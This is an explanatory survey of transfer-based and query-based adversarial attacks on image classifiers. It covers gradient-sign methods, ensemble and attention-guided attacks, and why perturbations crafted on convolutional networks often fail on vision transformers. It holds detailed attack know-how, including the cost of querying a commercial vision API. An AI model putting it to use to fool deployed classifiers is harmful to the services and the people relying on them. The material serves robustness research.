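# Black-box adversarial attacks across network architectures using distilled attention

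## Adversarial images, black-box access and queries

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In image classification, where a neural network assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest amount an ordinary image file can record.

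In the white-box setting, an attacker can read the parameters of the model under attack, called the target model, and directly calculate how to alter an image to fool it. Online services rarely publish their models, so attacks on them are usually black-box, meaning the attacker can at most send in images and read the answers. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial image on a different model that they control, called a surrogate, and hopes that it also fools the target. This requires no contact with the target but often fails when the two networks differ in design. The attacker can instead send the target many variants of the image, each one a query, and use the answers to refine it. Querying is more reliable but can take hundreds or thousands of attempts.

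A newer line of work combines the two. The attacker first trains an image generator, guided by maps of the image regions that matter to two networks with different architectures, and then tries the generated images on the target with few queries. The main example is Joint Attention Distillation (JAD), which Li, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Latent Danger Zone* (2025).

### The perturbation budget

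Write x for an image as a list of pixel values, y for its correct label and F for the classifier. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example for F when

F(x) = y, F(x′) ≠ y, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The last condition limits the maximum norm (written ℓ∞) of the change, which is the largest change to any one value. It does not limit how many values change. The number ε is the perturbation budget.

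Colour images usually store red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Many papers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so they write ε as a fraction of 255. A red value of 120 can move to anywhere from 112 to 128 with ε = 8/255, and from 104 to 136 with ε = 16/255, a maximum shift of about 6% of the full range. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, call 16/255 common practice for transfer attacks, and JAD uses it too. The attacker must also stay inside the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, so a value of 250 can rise by only 5. Some experiments instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2), and budgets under the two norms are not interchangeable.

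To explain why such small changes matter, Goodfellow and colleagues start with a model that computes a weighted sum of its n inputs. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. For a fixed ε, the effect grows with n, which is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Deep networks are not linear, but they argue that these networks behave linearly enough over short distances for small changes to add up in the same way.

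### Gradient-sign attacks on a surrogate

The fast gradient sign method follows from this argument. The attacker computes the surrogate's loss L, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of L gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The attacker then moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

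x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

If three pixel values are 120, 45 and 252, the loss gradients are 0.03, −0.01 and 0.002 per level, and the budget is 8 levels, the values become 128, 37 and 255. The third changes by only 3 levels because 255 is the top of the range. If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by 8 × 0.03 + 8 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.002 = 0.326. The second value changes as much as the first, even though its gradient is only a third as large, because the maximum norm limits each pixel separately, and changing one pixel less wouldn't allow a larger change to another.

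A single long step can miss because a real loss surface curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. Whenever a value strays more than ε from the original, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues studied PGD at length in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. According to Wang and colleagues, a usual setting is ten steps of 1.6/255 under a budget of 16/255.

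That is a result about the model whose gradients the attacker has. For transfer, iterating can backfire, because the image comes to exploit quirks of the surrogate that the target does not share. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with a running total of past ones,

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁,

and stepped along the sign of g. The factor μ sets how much of the past carries over, and dividing by the gradient's total absolute size keeps one steep step from swamping the rest. They built images on Inception v3 and tried them on Inception v4, both convolutional networks. The single step fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of images and Inception v4 on 28.2%. Plain iteration raised the first figure to 100% and lowered the second to 22.8%. With momentum the figures were 100% and 48.8%. Complete success on the surrogate therefore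 says little about the target.

### What the attacker can learn from the target

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, collected 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by threat model, meaning the assumptions each makes about the attacker's knowledge and access. The most informative black-box interface returns a confidence score for every class, so an attacker can tell whether a change made the correct label slightly less likely, long before the label changes. Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely classes. Others return only the predicted label, so most small changes to the input produce no visible response. Label-only attacks usually start with a picture that the target already misclassifies and move it gradually towards the original. In the most restrictive setting, only a transfer attack works because the attacker cannot query the target before the real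 attempt, as with malware that has to get past a scanner on somebody else's machine.

Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for interfaces that return just the few highest scores, although real services commonly use such interfaces. They use the term "hybrid attacks" for attacks that use both surrogate models and queries.

Even where attackers can query a model, its operator can limit the rate of queries, charge for them or detect a suspicious stream of near-identical images. Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, paid Google's Cloud Vision service $1.50 per 1,000 queries. Their attack succeeded on 84% of 50 images, and each success took a mean of 314 queries, which cost about 47 cents. At that price, charging for queries does little to deter an attack on a single image, and rate limits and detection probably matter more.

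The difficulty of an attack also depends on its goal. An untargeted attack changes the pixels to raise the loss for the correct label, y, so that the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a particular wrong label, y*. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) tests both kinds on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Its simplest baseline, which follows only a surrogate's gradient, succeeded on 39.8% of images in untargeted attacks and 14.8% in targeted attacks against a 272-layer convolutional network.

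### Counting successes and queries

The attack success rate is the share of test images on which the attack succeeds within its budgets, but papers differ on which budgets apply. *Back in Black* (2021) shows that some papers count any misclassification, while others also require the attack to stay within a fixed number of queries, a fixed ε, or both. The query budget, the most queries an attack may make on one image before it counts as failed, also varies. It is 1,000 for JAD, 2,000 for Li, Ji and colleagues, 10,000 for Ma and colleagues and 20,000 in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019). A method can look strong at one budget and weak at another, so *Square Attack* (2019), which presents a random-search attack, treats the range up to 200 queries separately from the usual 10,000.

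Papers also report the mean and median number of queries, and both can mislead. Suppose three attacks are tested on the same ten images, with a budget of 1,000 queries per image. Attack A fools the target on the first query for six images, needs 94 queries for the seventh and 700 for the eighth, and fails on the last two. Attack B does the same on the first eight but also fools the target on the last two, after 900 and 950 queries. Attack C sends only one query per image, so it succeeds only on the first six.

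| Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Mean over successes | Mean with failures counted as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1 | 100 | 280 |
| B | 100% | 1 | 265 | 265 |
| C | 60% | 1 | 1 | 400.6 |

The median query count is 1 for all three attacks because each succeeds on the first query for more than half the images, so the median carries no information about the hard ones. The mean over successes reverses the correct order of the attacks. B's mean includes the queries it spent on the two difficult images that A abandons, and C appears to need almost no queries. Counting each failure as the full query budget gives the correct order, though that value is a penalty and not the number of queries sent (C sent ten in all).

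Published results show the same effects. On CIFAR-10 under a maximum-norm limit, the surrogate-gradient baseline of Ma and colleagues has a median of 3 queries against each of two networks, but means of 72 and 120. In one experiment, it succeeded on 39.8% of images with a mean of 152 queries per success, while Square Attack succeeded on 99.8% with a mean of 767. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries reverses the order, with means of roughly 6,080 for the baseline and 785 for Square Attack. Ma and colleagues report the success-only means in their main tables and the means over all images in a supplement.

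Li, Ji and colleagues report both means, warning that the success-only mean "gives a false sense" of attacks that often fail. They also plot success rate against queries, which shows how often an attack succeeds at each query budget. The *Parsimonious* paper instead compares attacks only on images that the weakest of them fooled. On those images, its method needed 53% fewer queries than Bandits, an earlier attack, compared with 33% fewer when calculated from the ordinary means.

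Li and colleagues report a success rate of 93.69% and a mean of 2.41 queries for JAD's targeted attacks on the convolutional network ResNet-50. That mean cannot include failed attacks counted at the full 1,000 queries each, because they alone would raise it above 63.

### Training one network to imitate another

An attacker can adapt a surrogate model instead of using it as it is, and knowledge distillation is one way to do this. Distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's probabilities for all classes, so the student learns from these rather than from the correct label alone. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) developed the method to compress large models. Much of the useful information is in the small probabilities. For example, a picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still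 far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

Because those probabilities are often too tiny to affect training, the method softens them. A network produces a raw score zᵢ for each class and converts it to a probability

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the scores for car, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005. At T = 5 they are 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09, and the ordering of the wrong answers becomes something the student can learn from.

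Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when also trained to match the large network's softened outputs. In another run, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one offset in its output layer, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although its only information about 3s during training came from the probabilities the large network produced for images of other digits.

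A student model can copy more than its teacher's outputs. In attention distillation, it learns to match a map of how heavily the teacher weights each image region.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image. Each number in a layer's output depends on a small neighbourhood of the layer below. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so when a pattern shifts in the image, the response shifts with it. Later layers draw on progressively wider areas of the image, so the network combines information from distant parts only gradually.

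The vision transformer (ViT), introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, builds in much less of this. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and adds a learned code for the patch's position. A 224-by-224 image gives 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. One extra vector, the class token, joins the sequence. In every layer, self-attention computes for each vector a set of weights over all the vectors, including itself, and uses them to mix in information from the others. A patch in one corner can therefore influence a patch in the opposite corner from the first layer on. The base model has 86 million parameters and 12 of these layers, each with 12 sets of weights (heads) computed in parallel. The final classifier uses only the class token.

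The class token's attention weights over the 196 patches form a 14-by-14 grid that roughly shows which parts of the image the transformer relies on. A standard CNN has no such weights, so JAD uses the CNN's gradients to derive a comparable map.

The transformers of Dosovitskiy and colleagues scored a few percentage points below CNNs of similar size when trained only on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. When pre-trained on 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat the CNNs. Either design is therefore a serious choice for a working classifier, so an attacker facing an unknown service cannot assume that the target has the same architecture as the surrogate.

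## Why images that fool convolutional networks often fail on transformers

A perturbation computed on one network fools another only if the second network's loss also rises along it. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned this into a condition on the two models' gradients. Write g for the gradient of the target's loss at the original image, ĝ for the surrogate's gradient at the same image, and δ for the change the attacker makes. For small changes, the target's loss rises by roughly the inner product

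Δℓ ≈ δ · g = Σᵢ δᵢgᵢ.

The attacker cannot see g and has to choose δ from ĝ. If the budget ε limits the Euclidean length of the change, the best choice is to move the full distance along ĝ, and the target's loss then rises by

Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With white-box access cos θ is 1. The cosine, or gradient alignment, is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

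Suppose an image has only two pixel values, the attack has a Euclidean budget of 10 levels, and the target's loss gradient is (0.03, 0.04) per level. A white-box attack then raises the target's loss by 0.5. Surrogate A has the gradient (0.04, 0.03). Moving along it changes the pixels by 8 and 6 levels and raises the target's loss by 8 × 0.03 + 6 × 0.04 = 0.48, an alignment of 0.96. Surrogate B has the gradient (0.04, −0.03), which is just as steep but has the wrong sign for the second pixel. Moving along it changes the pixels by 8 and −6 levels, which raises B's own loss by 0.5 but leaves the target's loss unchanged, because 8 × 0.03 − 6 × 0.04 = 0.

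Under the maximum norm, the attack uses only the signs of ĝ, so its effect on the target depends on how often ĝ and the target's gradient share a sign, with more weight on pixels where the target's gradient is large. For an image with 150,528 values, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.003. Modest alignment can still be enough, because a white-box attack usually raises the loss much further than it needs to.

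Demontis and colleagues name two other factors. One is ‖g‖, the size of the target's own gradient, which affects how easily an attack from any surrogate can fool the target. The other is how much the surrogate's loss surface would change if the attacker retrained it on a fresh sample of data. If it would change a lot, the maximum that the attack finds is probably specific to one training run. They tested the theory on images of the digits 8 and 9, among other data, with support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests. Better-aligned surrogates transferred better, and simpler, more strongly regularised models usually made better surrogates. The tests included no transformers, and a perturbation budget of 16/255 takes an image well beyond the range where a linear approximation is safe.

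Later work puts more weight on smoothness. *TRS* (2021), a defence, trains several networks together and adds a penalty for every pair, designed to keep their gradients dissimilar and their losses smooth. Dissimilar gradients are not enough on their own, because on a sharply curved loss surface two gradients that are perpendicular at the original image can line up a short distance away. For attacks, *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for images around which the surrogate's loss is both high and flat, since a narrow peak is probably specific to the surrogate. Its bound on how badly such an image can do against the target has three terms: the result on the surrogate, the flatness around the image, and the largest disagreement between the two models' losses nearby. The attacker can improve the first two using only the surrogate, but the third also depends on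 the target, so flatness cannot guarantee transfer between very different designs.

### How large the gap is

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) made an early systematic measurement of this transfer in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*. For each pair of models, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, ran three gradient attacks on one model, and recorded the highest rate at which the resulting images fooled the other. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of about 16/255, images crafted on the CNN ResNet-50 fooled the deeper ResNet-152 in 86.7% of cases and the transformer ViT-B/16 in 23.8%. Images crafted on ViT-B/16 fooled the larger ViT-L/16 in 89.1% of cases and ResNet-50 in 44.0%.

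White-box results suggest that transformers are not simply harder to fool. The two strongest attacks that Mahmood and colleagues ran reduced every model, both CNNs and transformers, to 0% accuracy. A review, *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), adds that early claims that transformers are more robust often came from comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller CNNs.

Transfer rates can also be low between CNNs. Mahmood and colleagues included Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are CNNs with the kind of large-scale pre-training usual for transformers. Adversarial images generated using the 50-layer BiT model fooled ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time, and fooled a larger BiT model at almost the same rate.

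The benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives more recent figures. They attacked ResNet-50 with dozens of methods, using 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255 for each, and tested the resulting images on three other CNNs and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The table shows untargeted success rates for five of the methods, with means calculated from their results.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Mean of three CNNs | ViT | Mean of four transformers |
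|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 29.3% | 7.5% | 12.3% |
| Momentum | 49.6% | 14.5% | 22.8% |
| PGN | 86.8% | 50.1% | 67.3% |
| MEF | 93.6% | 68.4% | 81.6% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 90.6% | 94.8% |

PGN and MEF search for flat regions of the surrogate's loss. OPS accumulates gradients over random transformations and perturbations of the image. The gap between convolutional networks and transformers is 27 points with momentum and 4 with OPS, so a single CNN can be a good surrogate for a transformer if the attack is strong enough. Comparing a new method only with momentum will make the problem look harder than it now is.

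In targeted attacks, which used 300 steps instead of ten, OPS reached the chosen wrong label on 20% to 27% of images for the three CNNs and 13.0% for ViT. L2T, a method that learns which transformations to apply, had the strongest targeted results in the benchmark's comparison of input transformations. It succeeded on 79% to 89% of images for the CNNs and 41.5% for ViT.

### Proposed causes

The most common explanation is that CNNs rely on local texture, such as the pattern of a cat's fur, while transformers rely more on overall shape. Texture lies mostly in an image's high spatial frequencies, and shape mostly in its low ones. *Season* (2026) attributes the poor transfer to this difference, since an attack that follows a CNN's raw gradient fills the image with fine noise that has little effect on a transformer. To improve transfer, it splits the gradient into low- and high-frequency parts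 and steers the fine noise towards the background so that it does not disturb the shapes in the foreground.

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) provides some direct evidence about frequencies from a filtering test on CIFAR-10 with three transformers. The experimenters filtered both attacked and untouched images by frequency, then compared the models' accuracy on the two sets. Accuracy on the attacked images dropped even at low and middle frequencies, where common attacks on transformers did most of their damage. This doesn't establish that moving a CNN's perturbation into those frequencies would make it transfer.

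Two methods in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues roughly test that idea. TIM blurs the gradient before each step, which removes fine detail. Adding it to the momentum attack raised the success rate on ViT only from 14.5% to 15.3%, and lowered it on the other three transformers (on Swin, from 28.1% to 19.0%). SSM randomly rescales the image's frequency components before computing the gradient, and reached 50.7% on ViT. Removing high frequencies is apparently not enough, and varying the input so that the perturbation cannot depend on one particular mix of frequencies seems to help much more.

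The evidence that transformers rely more on shape than on texture comes mainly from other tasks. *In Transformer We Trust?* reports that transformers correctly classified 28.1% of ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, compared with 6.5% for comparable BiT models. The review also notes that transformers are more sensitive than ResNets to changes in an image's phase, the part of its frequency description that determines where edges and shapes lie. Both results fit the explanation, but neither measures whether adversarial images transfer between architectures.

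A third proposal is that transformers and CNNs may reach the same label through different intermediate features, because transformers combine distant parts of an image earlier than CNNs do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their results arise because the two families extract information differently and attend to different regions, but they did not test this separately.

However, their figures include two networks without attention, MLP-Mixer and ResMLP. Like a vision transformer, these cut the image into patches and mix information across the whole of it. With the strongest attack, images made using the CNN Inception-v3 fooled them in 65.3% and 72.3% of cases, respectively, compared with 96.7% and 99.5% for images made using ViT-B/16. This suggests that transfer depends more on patches and early global mixing than on attention itself, although similar training recipes could also contribute.

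Of the four transformers in the benchmark, ViT was the hardest to fool with every attack in the table above. The easiest were Visformer, which contains convolutional layers, and Swin, which restricts attention to local windows. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) shows that ViT-Base and Visformer have different gradient sensitivities for the same image, and so produce different perturbations.

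Natural images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) argue in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* that different classifiers' decision boundaries partly agree within that region but diverge outside it, and that iterative attacks drift outside. Their method passes each intermediate image through a filter, such as resizing or denoising, before computing the gradient. Over ten steps, it shifted the internal features of transformers about twice as much as an existing combination of attacks did, and those of CNNs a third more. A larger gain on transformers would be expected if they are right. However, the method also learns a better starting perturbation from sampled variants of the surrogate, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the filter.

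### Why the direction of transfer matters

Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks in both directions between Inception-v3, a CNN, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. Every attack transferred better from the transformer to the CNN than the other way, by between 27 and 50 percentage points. The attack that was weakest against ViT-B/16 succeeded 20.4% of the time from the CNN to the transformer and 66.6% from the transformer to the CNN. Their own attack succeeded 56.7% and 84.1% of the time, respectively.

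Gradient alignment alone cannot produce this difference, because the angle between two gradients is the same whichever model the attacker starts from. The targets must also differ in how easily their loss rises past the point where the label changes, or the surrogates must differ in how useful their gradients remain over a long distance. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes between different kinds of model, so the first possibility is hard to check directly.

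The direction is also less consistent than those results suggest. These are some of the pairs that Mahmood and colleagues measured:

| Pair of models | Images | Transformer to CNN | CNN to transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 at 224 pixels, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 43.7% | 18.8% |
| ViT-L/16 at 512 pixels, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 28.4% | 24.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 13.9% | 9.0% |
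| ViT-B/16, ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 9.0% | 22.2% |

Image size clearly affects transfer. Giving the same transformer larger images cuts its advantage over ResNet-50 as a surrogate from 25 points to 4, and makes it slightly worse than ResNet-152. Even between the two versions of ViT-L/16, attacks succeed only 64.5% of the time from the smaller image size to the larger and 43.4% in reverse. By contrast, attack images made on ViT-L/16 at 224 pixels fool ViT-B/16 90.9% of the time. Image size could also distort the CIFAR results. A 16-pixel patch covers a quarter of a CIFAR image, so transformers with patches of this size normally work on enlarged copies, while ResNet-56 is designed for the original size.

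But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, and the direction still reverses between them. The datasets differ mainly in their number of classes, which is ten for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. ViT-B/16 was easier to fool on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 with images made on any CNN in the study. ResNet-56 was harder to fool, even with images made on a second copy of itself (70.8%, down from 85.9%). These shifts seem to come from changes in the targets and their training, and to have little to do with convolution or attention.

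Pre-training may also affect transfer, since the BiT models and the transformers share a pre-training regime. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images from ViT-B/16 fooled the 50-layer BiT model in 43.4% of cases, about three times the rate for ResNet-56. On ImageNet, however, images from ViT-B/16 fooled BiT and ResNet-50 about equally often, so the shared regime explains at most part of the pattern.

Some networks are also poor surrogates. On ImageNet, adversarial images made on ResNet-50 fooled the 50-layer BiT model in 55.3% of cases, while those made on BiT fooled ResNet-50 in 24.7%. This gap between two CNNs is larger than the one between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. A possible reason is that BiT's gradients are reliable only over short distances. After a single full-budget step, the largest BiT model still classified 60.9% of images correctly, compared with 11.8% for ResNet-50, although iterated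 attacks reduced both to zero. That BiT model was also the weakest of the seven surrogates, never fooling another model more than 28% of the time. Short-range gradients can't be the whole explanation, since ViT-B/16 also withstood the single step better than ResNet-50 but was the better surrogate.

If the attacker can use only one surrogate, the evidence favours a transformer for attacking ordinary ImageNet classifiers at 224 pixels. Wang and colleagues' results do not settle this, because they ran different attacks on ViT and ResNet-50, and most of the ViT attacks were designed for transformers. For small images, there seems to be no general rule.

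### Attacking several surrogates at once

The simplest remedy is to build one image against several models. In an ensemble attack, the attacker combines the surrogates' outputs or losses and follows the gradient of the combination. With losses Lᵢ and weights wᵢ that sum to 1, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(Σᵢ wᵢ∇ₓLᵢ(xₜ, y)),

where α is the step size. Directions that raise every model's loss add up, while those peculiar to one model tend to cancel.

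In the two-pixel example, surrogate B's gradient was (0.04, −0.03) and its attack had no effect on the target. Another surrogate, C, has the gradient (−0.01, 0.05), and an attack using C alone would raise the target's loss by 0.33. The sum of the two gradients is (0.03, 0.02), and moving 10 levels along it raises the target's loss by 0.47, close to the white-box maximum of 0.5. B's gradient has the wrong sign for the second pixel and C's has the wrong sign for the first, so adding them largely cancels the errors. With real gradients, the errors will usually cancel less completely.

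Some images can fool both families within the usual perturbation limit. Mahmood and colleagues blended the gradients of a BiT model and a ViT-L/16, weighting the transformer's part by its attention map, and attacked a defence that picks one of the two models at random for each image. The attack succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet, which implies that at least about 84% of the images fooled both models. But they had white-box access to both models, which a transfer attacker lacks.

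Adding more models of one family helps. Wang and colleagues attacked four CNNs together, weighting them equally and using momentum. This raised the success rate on ViT from 14.5% with ResNet-50 alone to 32.2%, and the mean over the four transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%. These rates are still well below what OPS achieves with one CNN.

In *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite direction, using four transformers as surrogates. They made three randomised variants of each: one drops some attention heads, one randomly scales attention scores and one mixes internal features. They chose how much randomness to use by testing each variant's images on the other three surrogates. They also gave more weight to models whose loss was lagging, and tripled the step size. With momentum, a plain ensemble fooled four unseen transformers in 73.6% of cases on average and four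 ordinary CNNs in 63.6%. The full method raised these rates to 99.1% and 94.6%.

Part of that improvement comes from a weak baseline. With equal weights and ordinary steps, the plain ensemble had not fully converged, and it fooled two of its own surrogates less than 80% of the time. Larger steps alone raised the average success rate from 48.1% to 65.5% across four underlying attacks and a wider set of CNN targets, some of them hardened against attack. The randomised variants alone raised it to 78.8%, so they account for most of the gain.

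A plain ensemble attack using four models needs four gradient calculations per step instead of one, and enough memory for all four models. Cao and colleagues run each of their twelve variants twice per step, making 24 calculations. In their timings, a plain ensemble attack took 395 seconds and theirs took 2,670, after a one-off tuning stage of 2,395 seconds. SMER, an earlier ensemble method, took 7,574 seconds and was less successful against CNNs.

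Strong attacks on a single surrogate also require a lot of computation. The attack by Zhang and colleagues calculates four gradients at each of 20 sampled points in each of ten steps, or 800 gradients per image, while plain iteration needs ten. With all of these methods, the attacker must repeat the whole optimisation for every new image.

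## Attention maps as a guide to where an image should be changed

The gradient of a surrogate's loss gives a direction in which to change each pixel, but under the maximum norm a sign-based attack changes background pixels as much as object pixels. An attention map scores how much each region matters to the surrogate. If the same regions matter to the target, an attacker can use the map to decide where to concentrate the attack. Researchers calculate these maps differently for CNNs and transformers but call both results attention.

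### Grad-CAM for convolutional networks

The usual method for a CNN is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids, called channels or feature maps, each with high values where one learned pattern appears. Write Aₖ[i,j] for the value of channel k at row i and column j, and s for the network's raw score for the class of interest. The calculation, as Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, first averages the gradient over all positions to give each channel one weight:

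αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂s / ∂Aₖ[i,j],

where Z is a normalising constant, usually the number of positions. It then adds up the weighted channels and replaces negative totals with zero:

H[i,j] = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ[i,j]).

Finally, it enlarges the grid H to the size of the image.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels of 2 by 2 values. Reading across the rows, channel 1 holds 4, 0, 1, 0 and has a weight of 0.2, and channel 2 holds 0, 2, 0, 3 and has a weight of −0.1. The weighted totals are 0.8, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.3. Replacing the negative totals with zero gives a map of 0.8, 0, 0.2, 0, in which the top-left corner has the highest value.

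Averaging the gradients can hide differences between positions. Channel 1's weight of 0.2 could come from gradients of 0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. A small change to its top-left value would then have no effect on the class score, yet that corner has the highest value in the map. This can happen in a ResNet's earlier layers, but not in its last convolutional layer, because the network averages each channel over all positions before classifying, which makes the gradient the same at every position in a channel. Grad-CAM also leaves out regions that count against the class, and its maps are coarse. For a 224-pixel image, ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell stands for a square 32 pixels wide.

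### Class-token attention for transformers

In each of a transformer's heads, every vector produces a query and a key by multiplication with learned matrices. If q is the class token's query and kⱼ is the key of patch j, the class token's weight on that patch is

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all patches and the class token itself. Averaging aⱼ over the heads gives one score per patch.

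In the base vision transformer d is 64, so the divisor is 8. Suppose there are only three patches, with inner products of 16, 8 and 0, and ignore the class token's weight on itself. After division by 8, the softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a second head has the same weights in reverse order, the averages are 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38, which hides that each head gives one patch most of its weight.

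These weights are not specific to any class, so the map is the same whether we want to know why the network predicted "dog" or why it did not predict "cat". They also leave out the value vectors. The head multiplies each patch's weight by its value vector, which comes from a third learned matrix, so a patch with a large weight but a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing to the class token. By the last layer, the vector at each position also contains information from other patches, so a high weight there does not necessarily mean that the pixels at that position matter.

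*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a mapping method called Grad-ECLIP, which addresses the first two omissions. Grad-ECLIP multiplies each patch's average attention weight by the inner product of the patch's value vector and the gradient of an output score, so the result depends on both the patch's contents and that output.

Grad-CAM estimates how much a region supports one class, while class-token attention measures how heavily the network draws on a position. The two maps can therefore differ on the same image even when both are computed correctly. JAD averages them into a joint attention map. Zou and colleagues avoid the mismatch by applying Grad-CAM to both network families, taking the transformer's channels from a normalisation layer in its final block.

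### The case for attacking the regions that matter

Attacks guided by attention assume that different networks classify the same image using similar features, an assumption stated in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (2022). *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020) argues that networks share heat maps even when their structures and weights differ. Its attack replaces the usual classification loss with one calculated from the heat map, which made the adversarial images transfer considerably better.

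In the same year, Wu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention*, kept the classification loss and added an attention term. Their attack looks for an image x′ within the perturbation budget that maximises

L(x′, y) + λ · D(H(x′), H(x)),

where H is the surrogate's Grad-CAM map, D measures the distance between two maps and λ sets the balance between the terms. The second term rewards an image for shifting the surrogate's attention away from where it was. They reasoned that an ordinary iterative attack overfits to one surrogate, and that damage to the features behind the map should carry over because diverse architectures are likely to use them too. On ImageNet classifiers, their attack outperformed the best existing methods in both white-box and black-box tests.

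This attack has done badly in later comparisons. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Wang and colleagues found that it transferred to other CNNs about as well as plain iteration and much less well than momentum. It did much worse on transformers. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran it on four transformers and tested the images on eight. It fooled them in only 1% to 4% of cases, compared with 20% to 35% for plain iteration. They attribute this to differences in which regions are important to each transformer.

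That can only be part of the explanation. If the attention term were merely useless, the classification loss should still have produced results close to plain iteration. A rate this low suggests that the attention term outweighed the classification loss, perhaps because the weight λ suited CNNs, where the maps and their gradients have a different scale.

Zou and colleagues provide further evidence that attention maps differ between models. In 1,000 ImageNet images, they used random noise to cover the regions that ResNet-18 relies on. Accuracy fell by as much as 30% for CNNs but by less than 10% for transformers. They conclude that the two families rely on different regions, but transformers may just be more robust to missing parts of an image.

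Maps can also differ within the transformer family. Zhang, Bai and colleagues took the 20% of patches that each image encoder scored highest and divided the number shared by two encoders by the number that either had selected. This overlap was 0.16 between the encoder SigLIP and a large version of CLIP, and 0.10 between SigLIP and a smaller CLIP. Two random selections of 20% would score about 0.11, since they would share 4% of the patches and together cover 36%. For these encoders, one model's map is therefore almost no help in predicting where another's will be high. A Grad-ECLIP map based on a caption of the image matched LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, more closely, at 0.22. This suggests that maps tied to a particular output may be a better guide to the target than maps of raw attention.

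### Weighting features by importance

A related group of attacks works on a hidden layer instead of on the map. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) gives every value in the layer a weight wₖ[i,j] and searches for an image that minimises

Σ wₖ[i,j] · Aₖ(x′)[i,j].

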